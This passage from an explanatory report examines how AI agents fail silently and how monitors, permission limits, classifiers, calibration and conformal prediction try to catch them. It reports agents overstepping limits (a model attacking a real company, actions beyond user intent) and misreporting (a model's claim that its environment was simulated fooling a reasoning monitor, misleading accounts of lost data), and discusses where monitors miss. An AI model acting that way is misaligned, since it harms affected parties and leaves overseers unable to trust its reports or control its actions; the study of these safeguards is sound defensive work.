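A failure can go undiscovered for months. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August. It had already searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models wrote and did) for such incidents and found the other three. It missed this one because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs in which the models had internet access.

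Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring about incidents of this kind, but the first scan worked because internet access leaves recognisable traces, such as web addresses. An unstated assumption about fiscal quarters leaves no such trace, so this kind of scan could not pick it out.

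The agent's own explanation can also mislead whoever checks its work. Anthropic tested several automatic monitors on the records of its first three incidents. A new live monitor, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A monitor that relies on an agent's account of its surroundings has the same weakness as a vehicle monitor that relies on the driving system's perception.

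Checking an agent's actions avoids some of this problem. A monitor can detect that an agent contacted an outside system without determining what the agent believed. Lemkin didn't need to judge whether the Replit agent was sincere about the lost data, because he could find out whether the data was recoverable by trying to restore it.

Once someone suspects a failure, its cause can be easier to study in an agent than in a car, even if the agent's failure was harder to notice. With a full record of the agent's actions, investigators can return it to a chosen point in its work, change one piece of evidence and see what it does next. NHTSA can't put a driver and a Tesla back in the same low sun to test whether adding a chime to the alert would change what happens.

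### Small errors over 200 steps

Long tasks give an agent many chances to make a mistake that nobody sees. Suppose that 0.5% of its steps contain an unnoticed error and that each step is independent of the others. The chance that a step is free of such errors is 99.5%, so the chance of at least one error in 200 steps is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The same calculation gives the risk for tasks of other lengths.

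| Steps in the task | Chance of at least one unnoticed error |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 22% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 500 | 92% |

A supervisor who watched 20 steps would most likely see nothing wrong and might reasonably decide to leave the agent alone. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, enough time for far more than 20 steps.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. If an agent misunderstands which quarter its user means, it may filter the wrong dates, calculate the wrong total and draw the wrong chart, so one mistake produces several bad steps. Suppose errors always come in runs of ten. To keep the average at 0.5% of steps, a new run must begin on only about one step in 2,000, and the chance that one begins during a 200-step task is:

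1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

The average number of bad steps is the same, but they fall in far fewer tasks. Differences between tasks have a similar effect. If an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks because they are familiar, and errs on 1% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is still 0.5%, but only 43% of 200-step tasks contain an error. The 63% is therefore probably too high for an agent whose mistakes cluster, and a developer who knew only the average error rate couldn't tell by how much.

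Clustering also affects how easily a person can find the errors. If only one of the 200 steps is bad, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has a 10% chance of including it. If ten are bad, the chance of including at least one rises to about 66%. The reviewer still has to recognise the step as wrong, which may be difficult if it follows sensibly from the original misunderstanding.

Some errors do no harm, and a later step may expose others. An agent that misspells a column name will probably get an error message when it runs the query, but one that chooses the wrong existing column may not. The errors that remain undetected at the end of a task are therefore often the ones that look most like correct work.

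Running the task again won't necessarily reveal these failures either. In Anthropic's incident with Opus 4.7, the model attacked the same real company in each of four separate runs of an exercise, so someone who compared the runs would have found that they agreed.

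## Can an agent's operating limits be fixed in advance?

A company can limit the damage from a mistake without detecting the mistake. If an agent's account has no permission to delete records, the agent can't delete them, even if it is confident that it should. Developers already set many limits like this. These limits work well when they depend on facts that software can read from a proposed action, such as how much money it would move, but they can't detect whether the agent has understood its instructions.

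### Limits already in use

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally runs in a sandbox, an area that the operating system closes off from the rest of the computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the internet. Claude Code has rules that allow an action, forbid it or require approval. Anthropic notes that the software around the model enforces these rules, so a prompt can change what Claude tries to do but not what the rules permit.

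| Limit | Trigger | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox in Codex | The agent tries to edit a file outside the project folder or use the internet | Codex asks the user for approval |
| Destructive actions in Codex | A connected app's label marks the requested action as destructive | Codex asks the user for approval |
| Forbidden actions in Claude Code | The requested action matches a rule | The software blocks it, and Claude usually tries another approach or reports the problem |
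| Cap on turns for Claude agents | The agent has used its last permitted turn | The run ends with an error |
| Spending cap for Claude agents | The running cost reaches the cap | The session pauses before its next request to the model |

A turn is one pass in which the model responds and the software runs any tools it requested. Anthropic's developer guide describes an agent that fixes failing tests. It runs the tests in the first turn, reads the code in the second, and edits the code in the third. A cap of two turns would stop it before it edited any code.

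The spending cap covers the model, web searches and running time. A request already under way still finishes, so a session with a 50-cent cap might stop at 53 cents, according to Anthropic's *Session budgets*. The session keeps its history and files and resumes if someone raises the cap.

Some limits take effect after repeated errors. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the Singapore government agency IMDA, recommends alerts when an agent fails several times to call a tool. It also describes an agent from the company Cyber Sierra that fills in security questionnaires. If the agent can't get an answer past two automatic checks within three attempts, the software ends its run.

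### A second model that checks each action

Written rules work poorly for commands that can do almost anything. A command that begins with "python" might print today's date or erase a folder. Both companies therefore offer a separate model that checks proposed actions before they run.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode limits what Claude can do. Claude can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because people can review and reverse those edits. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. More than 20 default rules describe what to block, such as mass deletions of cloud storage or attempts to turn off logging. Rules that forbid an action outright still apply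 before the classifier does.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the software ends the run.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. This avoids the weakness of the monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's claim that its entire environment was simulated.

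Codex has a similar feature. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate it with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them. Without the feature, Codex would have interrupted a user for each of the other 720. Instead, a reviewing agent approved 713 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and asked the user about the other three. If a review fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

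These classifiers catch most dangerous actions but not all. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do more than its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them (about nine). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic had accepted more missed dangers in return for far fewer needless blocks. The quick decision alone missed only 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the full process.

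In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A separate model can assess the action as well as anyone, but, like the agent, it has to guess what the user meant.

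### What software can observe about an action

A vehicle's operating limit is useful because engineers define it in advance, sensors can observe the condition it depends on, a monitor separate from the driving system checks it, and the vehicle has a tested safe response when it reaches the limit. An agent's limits can meet the same four requirements when they concern the type, amount or target of an action.

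| Condition | What software can read directly | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action | The tool and the command | Everything that a script will do when it runs |
| Amount | The sum in a payment request | Whether the customer is owed that sum |
| Target | The account, file or web address | Whether the user meant that one |
| The request was understood | Nothing | Whether the agent's interpretation matches the user's |
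| The answer is correct | Nothing in most cases | Whether an answer that passes the available checks is right |

Even the first three depend on good information. Codex's rule about destructive actions in connected apps relies on a label supplied with the tool, so the rule misses any destructive action that lacks the label. An agent can also choose the wrong target when the target is clearly visible. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A rule could confirm that the job was on the company's own system, but not that it was the one the user meant.

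For the last two conditions, a developer can write a rule but can't base it on a measurement. "Ask if the request is ambiguous" depends on a model to judge whether the request is ambiguous, and an agent that sees only one meaning will carry on without asking. Tests can partly stand in for correctness, so a rule that blocks the release of code that fails its tests is worth having. It will still let through errors that the tests don't cover.

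People can test most limits on an agent's actions before relying on them. OpenAI provides a command that runs any other command in the Codex sandbox, so developers can see what the sandbox blocks. Testing matters because limits can be wrong too. In Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, the models should have had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open.

What happens when an agent reaches a limit also needs testing. Blocking an action before it starts usually leaves everything as it was, but stopping an agent halfway through a job may not. If an agent reaches its turn limit after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, the company has records in two places and no final report. A car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches its limits, and this agent would need an equivalent, such as a way to restore the old database.

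### A refund agent with a $200 limit

Suppose a shop's agent can issue refunds of up to $200 by itself and must ask a person about anything larger. It misreads an order and tries to refund $5,000 instead of $50. The software compares the amount with the limit and stops the payment.

The agent then misunderstands the shop's returns policy and refunds $150 each to 60 customers who aren't entitled to anything:

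60 × $150 = $9,000

Every payment is within the limit, so nobody gets a question. The shop loses more than the large mistake would have cost.

A cumulative cap helps limit the loss from repeated mistakes. If the agent must also ask before its refunds exceed $1,000 in a day, it can make six mistaken refunds, worth $900. The seventh would bring the total to $1,050, so a person must review it. If all 60 refunds would have happened on the same day and the person spots the problem, the loss falls from $9,000 to $900.

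But if the agent makes six of these mistakes a day for ten days, it stays under the cap and the shop still loses $9,000. The cap counts correct refunds as well as mistaken ones, so it would also interrupt the agent after a product recall, when hundreds of customers are owed money. A wrongly refused refund would never trigger the cap, because no money is paid out.

The period a cap covers matters as much as its size. When a company sets a session budget for a Claude agent that runs repeatedly, the budget applies to each session separately. That budget limits the cost of running the agent, but a refund cap designed the same way would fail badly here. If the agent starts a new session for each customer, each of the 60 sessions pays out $150 against its own $1,000 cap, for a total of $9,000.

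Cumulative caps work best when someone knows roughly what the total should be. IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources caps the bank transfer at the total base salary plus a margin. If salaries came to $500,000 and the margin was 2%, the cap would limit any total overpayment to $10,000. The cap alone would not catch an error that swapped two employees' pay, since the total would be the same.

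### Why limits hold when self-assessment fails

The $200 limit stops the $5,000 refund even if the agent is 99% confident in it. Agents are often overconfident about their own work, but this doesn't weaken the limit, because the limit doesn't depend on their confidence.

A fixed limit also stays the same when a company switches to a new model, even if that model asks for help less often. If the payment software enforces the limit, neither model can issue a $201 refund without approval.

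An auditor can check such a limit without studying the model, by reading the rule, requesting a refund of $201 and seeing whether the software stops it. Terminal 3's system also records each action it blocks, so investigators can review the record later. To check an agent that relies on its own judgement, the auditor would have to run many realistic tasks and work out which of them needed a person.

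For these reasons, IMDA advises organisations to prefer limits that software enforces the same way every time. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block access instead of telling the agent not to use it. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

### Work that nobody can list

Fixed limits suit a refund agent because it does one kind of task. An agent with more varied work needs many more rules, and someone or something has to decide which rule applies.

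Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers, based on how serious an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review the work. Its agent handles the lowest tier by itself. This tier makes up about 60% of requests and includes password resets and access requests. An engineer must approve the agent's actions in the next tier, about 30% of requests. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to security and permissions.

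Dayos fixed the tiers in advance, but the agent reads each request and determines how urgent and complex it is. An employee who writes "I can't open the payroll folder" might need routine access restored, or might be asking for a permission they shouldn't have. The first belongs in the lowest tier and the second in the highest. If the agent misreads the request, it can choose the wrong tier and still follow that tier's rules correctly.

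A developer can avoid this problem by requiring the user's approval for nearly every action. The agent then needs less judgement, but the user has to make dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day.

### When people stop reading the prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier put the figure at 93%. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would approve most of them, and a high rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. They may pay more attention to plans, or plans may be wrong more often.

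Anthropic tested whether people approve permission requests carefully or out of habit. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At some point in each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

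The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Anthropic also sells the classifier it compared them with. But the gap is very large, and the lower catch rate after many prompts is what fatigue would produce.

Anthropic examined sessions from ordinary use that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users weren't assigned to a mode at random and another model graded the harm.

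Frequent prompts also lead people to remove the limits. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python". By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules pre-approving some commands, and many of those rules would allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A looser limit may therefore protect users better than a strict one if they are less likely to switch it off.

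To catch the refund agent's mistaken $150 refunds, the shop could lower the agent's limit to $100. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 refunds between $100 and $200, of which 60 are mistaken. The reviewer would have to find those 60 among 940 correct refunds. If the reviewer caught errors at the same rate as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the lower limit would stop about 8 of them, and the shop would still lose $7,800 on the other 52. Checking refunds differs from checking commands, so the real rate could be much better or worse, but the shop shouldn't assume that a reviewer will catch every error they see.

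IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A reviewer who approves everything within a second probably isn't reading, but a low rejection rate alone is ambiguous because the agent may usually be right. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) recommends regular exercises using cases with known right answers. A shop could do this by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the reviewer's queue, with the system set never to pay them.

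In response to its results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team customers in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Operating domains and autonomy levels for agents

Several proposals would combine these separate limits into something like a vehicle's ODD, an idea that predates most current agents. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that general-purpose models have so many possible uses that nobody can properly assess their risks without first defining where they will operate. She proposed extending the ODD from automated driving to AI systems in general.

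*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, proposes a certified ODD for language-model agents, including those that control robots. The ODD would cover both what an agent can do and what it may do. For example, a robot might be able to cross a crowded hospital corridor, but hospital policy might bar it from doing so at certain hours. A monitor would estimate the state of the robot's surroundings, and a fixed check would always give the same verdict for the same estimate. This makes the check easy to audit, but if the monitor mistakes a crowded corridor for an empty one, the check will give the wrong verdict. Vehicle monitors have the same problem when they misread the road.

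The World Economic Forum's proposal is closer to a form that a company could fill in today. Its "Agent Capability and Authorization Profile" covers one agent in one workflow. It lists the users, systems, kinds of data, languages and jurisdictions involved, and sorts actions into permitted, conditional and prohibited. It names the people responsible and the changes that would require new approval. The shop's profile could restrict its agent to orders from one country, prohibit changes to customers' bank details and require approval above $200. The Forum developed the profile through meetings, workshops and interviews with practitioners, and describes it as an early contribution towards a standard. Those are reasonable ways to design a form, but they don't show that agents with a profile make fewer mistakes.

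Other proposals grade how independently an agent works. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. At the lowest level the user directs the work, and at the highest the user can only watch or switch the agent off. Under its proposal, an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools, instructions and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate, so a developer who updates an agent every month might have to renew the certificate each time, though minor changes could get a quicker review.

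Feng and colleagues sketched a test for assigning levels but did not run it. The agent would first attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of a chosen success rate, the tester would add approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent reached that rate. The test would measure how much help an agent needs to succeed, but not whether it knows when it needs help. With a required success rate of 90%, an agent could fail a tenth of the tasks without warning anyone and still qualify for the highest level.

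At the approver level, the user steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential, so the agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. A certificate for this level would therefore depend on the agent's self-assessment, which fixed limits are meant to replace. Feng and colleagues list as open questions how the agent can recognise such actions and how to stop users from approving requests without reading them.

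The field also has no agreed scale for agent autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) noted the lack of a standard measure, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still lists competing scales, based on the tasks an agent can perform, the agent's role or the user's role. Two agents could both be labeled "Level 3" and need quite different supervision, whereas carmakers and regulators at least share SAE's definitions.

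Some companies have already set their own levels. The drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels, with more review at each higher level, according to IMDA. MSD is building software that enforces its rules while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place. IMDA's account describes how MSD approves agents but gives no figures on how often approved agents go wrong. No published trial seems to have compared how often the same agent fails silently on the same work with and without an operating domain or certificate.

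## Can an agent's self-assessment be corrected or guaranteed?

Fixed limits don't show whether an agent has understood its task, so the agent has to judge this itself. Researchers have tried to make that judgement more reliable, with methods ranging from adjusting the agent's stated confidence afterwards to proving that an agent will ask for help before it causes a new kind of disaster. Methods that offer stronger guarantees also rely on stronger assumptions.

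### Correcting the numbers

If an agent gave itself a 90% chance on 200 past tasks and completed only 80 of them, its developer can have the software treat "90%" as 40% from then on. This is called recalibration. One common method, Platt scaling, converts confidence to log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) and fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to past results:

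corrected log-odds = *a* × stated log-odds + *b*

A simpler method, temperature scaling, uses only *a*. A confidence of 50% has log-odds of zero, so multiplying the log-odds by *a* cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below it, even when the model is usually wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested eleven small models. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, temperature scaling cut the calibration error (ECE) from 0.69 to 0.26, while Platt scaling cut it to 0.03.

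Neither method can fix a wrong ranking. An agent might give 90% to a database migration that it will fail and 80% to a report that it will complete. Recalibration could lower these to 45% and 35%, but any threshold that sends the migration to a person will send the report too. This is why Kaddour and colleagues could remove nearly all of GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error by rescaling its estimates without helping it pick out bad patches. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents that use tools. Recalibration changed their AUROC by only 0.01, and their corrected confidence was barely more informative than giving every task the average success rate.

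A correction can change the ranking if it uses more than the stated number. For example, a developer could fit one correction for database tasks and another for coding tasks. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) goes further by using features of the agent's whole record of work.

The correction also has to suit the new tasks. In *BALAR* (2026), a paper on agents that ask questions to gather information, every model tested was overconfident on one set of tasks and underconfident on another. A correction fitted to the first set would have worsened the underconfidence on the second.

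### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can target the estimate itself. The usual training for reasoning models gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence after each answer and changed the reward to:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

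Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If a model has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.20 at a stated confidence of 100%, 0.27 at 90% and 0.36 at 60%, which is the maximum.

If the reward consisted only of the penalty, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. With the full formula, a model that states its true chance of being right gets an average reward equal to the square of that chance, so answers that are more likely to be right still get a higher reward.

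Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that came with background paragraphs. They had removed some of the paragraphs that contained the answers, so uncertainty was often justified. They compared the result with a version trained the ordinary way, then tested both on six other sets of questions.

| Questions | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
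|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Same kind as in training | Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Confidence reward | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model got better at ranking its answers, which recalibration can't achieve, and kept this improvement on unfamiliar questions. Its calibration held up less well, with an ECE of 0.21, which means its confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

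Newer work uses the same approach but hasn't solved this problem. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same Brier penalty. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, and reports that calibration on new subjects remains challenging. All three papers tested models on questions with a single answer, which are much simpler than long tasks with files and tools.

### Reading confidence from inside the model

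A model's internal activity may contain information about its chances of success that doesn't appear in its stated confidence. To extract it, researchers fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts success from the numbers the model computes as it processes text.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, applied probes before the model had written anything. On maths problems, their probe of GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.78 when the model reasoned briefly. With the longest reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell to 0.64. A more complex probe still reached 0.76, so the information seems to have been present in a form that the simple probe couldn't detect. Choosing a model for each problem with the probes matched the accuracy of the best single model on one set of maths problems, at up to 70% lower cost.

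Probes do much worse at detecting that an agent's current attempt is failing. As in the household-chores test, a probe can get a high AUROC just by recognising hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that completed one repair to Django, a web framework, in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor given only those two success rates has an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts.

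The researchers then probed two models that had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. They compared only successful and failed attempts at the same task, up to ten turns into the work. The average AUROC was 0.51 for both models, about the same as guessing. For one of the models, the data were good enough to rule out anything above about 0.55.

Recognising hard tasks is still valuable. With a fixed computing budget, an agent solved about 167 tasks when they were chosen by how often a different model had solved them and how much computing they needed, compared with 53 when it took each task in turn. Stopping bad attempts early would have helped only with a same-task AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. That range is only a rough guide for escalation, because asking a person has different downsides from stopping.

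Bad attempts became easier to detect as the work progressed, but they were harder to detect in stronger models. Predictions based on the visible record of the work had a same-task AUROC of 0.83 for the weakest of 17 models and below 0.50 (chance level) for the two strongest. If this pattern holds, this kind of monitoring will help least with the strongest agents, which people are most likely to leave unsupervised.

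### Conformal prediction and the robot that asks

Conformal prediction instead uses past cases to work out how cautious a system has to be, given that the model's confidence may be unreliable. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it in KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow instructions in everyday language, such as "place the bowl in the microwave". If the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which bowl the person means.

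A language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability. Before using the robot, the researchers collected 400 example situations and labelled the right option in each. Labelling took about an hour and a half for tasks with one step. For each situation they calculated:

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the right option

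A high score means that the model gave the right option little weight. To allow errors in 15% of cases, they sort the scores from smallest to largest and find the cutoff's position:

(400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341

The cutoff is the 341st smallest score. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff were 0.70, the robot would keep every option with a probability of at least 30%. If it gave the plastic bowl 50% and the metal one 35%, it would keep both and ask for help. If it gave the plastic bowl 90%, it would keep only that option and act.

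The guarantee is that the right option stays on the list in at least 85% of new cases. If a new case comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 401 positions among theirs. The right option passes the cutoff in 341 of those positions, or just over 85%. An unlucky set of 400 examples could lower the success rate by a couple of points, so Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cutoff to be 99% sure that the success rate with their set would be at least 85%.

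The calculation doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan in 87% of cases, compared with 62% when it never asked for help. It needed help in 67% of cases. After a switch to GPT-3.5, whose probabilities were worse, the robot still chose the right plan in 87% of cases but needed help in 86%. Poor self-assessment therefore led to more questions instead of more failures, which is better for many users.

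Tasks with several steps need a further change, because each action affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues treated a whole task as one case and scored it by the lowest probability given to the right option at any step. On a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot completed 74% of its 50 trials, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of all trials.

### What the guarantee leaves out

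In the kitchen, the robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because it couldn't always carry out the plan. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and doesn't extend to how well the robot sees or grips objects. It also holds only if the person answers correctly, which the remote assistant in Austin did not.

The 85% is an average over all cases, so the rate can be much lower for a dangerous group of them. A robot might keep the right option in 837 of 900 routine requests but in only 13 of 100 requests that involve metal and a microwave. Its total of 850 out of 1,000 would still meet the 85% guarantee.

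Researchers have since extended the method to software agents. *CORA* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a phone. A separate model scores the risk of each proposed action, and a cutoff on that score limits how often harmful actions go ahead. CORA met its target on data set aside for testing, although such data usually resemble the examples used to set the cutoff. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a group of models should pass a multiple-choice question to a person. The paper warns that the method doesn't guarantee safety for any single case or subgroup, and recommends monitoring for changes in the kinds of cases the system receives.

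Such changes void the guarantee, as *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes about its own method. The method still worked fairly well when the researchers changed the language or subject of the questions, but without a guarantee, users can't count on a system to keep performing well.

### Handing over partway through

KnowNo sets its cutoff once and applies it at every step. *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, the August 2026 paper that adjusts the escalation threshold for an imperfect helper, describes an agent that revises its estimate of success as it works. A small "junior" model starts on the answer. After each step, software uses Bayes' rule to update the junior's estimated chance of success from signals such as how evenly it spreads its probabilities over possible next words. If the estimate falls too low, a larger "senior" model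 takes over and receives the junior's work so far. The paper calls this method Bayesian self-escalation.

The simplest rule compares handing over now with letting the junior finish. The agent hands over if its chance of success is below:

senior's accuracy − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error) + (cost of finishing ÷ cost of an error)

In the paper's simulation, the senior is right 90% of the time. The simulation penalizes a handover 15% as much as an error, and each of the 40 steps 0.2% as much as an error. The threshold is therefore about 83% after the first step and 75% after the last.

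This rule hands over too early because it doesn't account for the chance that the next step will settle the question. The best rule in the simulation waits for more evidence. Its threshold stays below 10% until the final step, then jumps to 75%. It escalated 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, whereas the simple rule escalated 68%, got 93.4% right and cost more. Both rules beat the senior's 90% only because the simulation assumed the senior does equally well on easy and hard tasks, so comparing the rules with each other is more meaningful than comparing either with the senior.

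The paper also proves a limit on regret, the extra cost of acting on the agent's estimate instead of the best estimate that the signals allow. At the simple rule's threshold:

average regret ≤ cost of an error × average gap between the two estimates

If an error wastes 100 minutes and the estimates differ by 10 points on average, the regret is at most 10 minutes per task. Small gaps do little harm because they change the decision only when handing over and carrying on would waste nearly the same amount of time. The paper concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule.

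But an agent can have low regret and still fail often. If the signals contain no useful information, an agent that gives its average success rate as the estimate for every task has no regret, because no better estimate is available. The Brier score also penalises estimates that fail to separate good answers from bad ones, so the paper recommends it over ECE as a target for improvement.

To simulate an agent that is confidently wrong, the author changed some of the failing cases so that their signals looked like those of successes. As the share of such cases rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help on 37% of tasks, down from 47%.

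The test on real models was small, with only 257 short Python tasks. The junior was a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the senior was one with 7 billion. The junior solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the senior 80.9%. With a fixed threshold of 50%, the junior handed over 37% of tasks, on average less than a third of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. Together the two models generated slightly fewer tokens (pieces of text) than the junior did alone, because the junior stopped early on the tasks it handed over. The token count understates the computation used, since the larger model needs more computation per token.

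The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end. Each model attempted each task only once, so this figure may mostly reflect which tasks were hard, as in the Django example. The senior also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the junior failed, so no escalation rule could have changed the outcome on those 43. The test did not include the more patient rule that did best in the simulation.

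### Assuming the worst

All these methods learn from past successes and failures, so they offer little protection against a disaster that has never happened. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a theoretical agent designed for this case. A mentor, who could be a person, can choose an action on the agent's behalf.

The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it learns. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, such as 95%, and finds the plan with the best worst-case result across them. It also estimates how well the mentor would do, using a model of the mentor and a model of the world, each drawn at random according to its probability. The agent asks the mentor for help if the mentor's expected result exceeds the agent's worst-case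 result by more than a randomly chosen margin, or if every plan has a worst-case result of zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while its chance of asking falls towards zero. Their main safety theorem is, roughly, that if something has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to make it happen, even if nobody has listed the bad events in advance.

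An agent that manages a company's computers shows how the proof works. One of its models matches the real world exactly, except that deleting the backups brings zero reward forever. The agent's observations can't rule this model out, because nobody has deleted the backups. As long as the agent still considers this model, any plan that deletes the backups has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

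The theorem assumes that the agent considers the true model of the world from the start and that its models are rich enough to represent the event. A "sufficiently pessimistic" agent may also have to be extremely pessimistic. If the agent initially gives the backup-disaster model a probability of one in a million, the proof's bound gives 99% assurance only when the agent considers models covering 99.999999% of its belief. Letting the mentor act alone at first could reduce this requirement, because the true model gains probability as evidence builds up.

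The protection also covers only the first time something happens. If the mentor once deletes a backup for a good reason, the theorem no longer rules out the agent deleting one for a bad reason. It also doesn't distinguish harmful from useful novelty, so a very pessimistic agent would avoid both. Cohen and Hutter had no practical way to build a powerful version, because the calculations are manageable only with a very simple set of models. Their result is better evidence of what a guarantee would require than of how any current agent behaves.

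### When the condition fails unnoticed

A company might set an agent's cutoff using 400 requests from its sales staff, with a target of 85%. Later the finance staff begin to use the agent and make a fifth of the requests. If the right interpretation passes the cutoff in only 40% of theirs, the overall rate becomes:

(0.8 × 85%) + (0.2 × 40%) = 76%

The agent still applies the same cutoff, and nothing in its calculation shows that the guarantee no longer holds. It might even ask fewer questions, like the confidently wrong agent in the simulation. If the company knew about the change, it could give some of the old cases more weight to match the new mix. But *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains that this requires the old cases to cover every kind of new one, and the sales requests include no finance requests.

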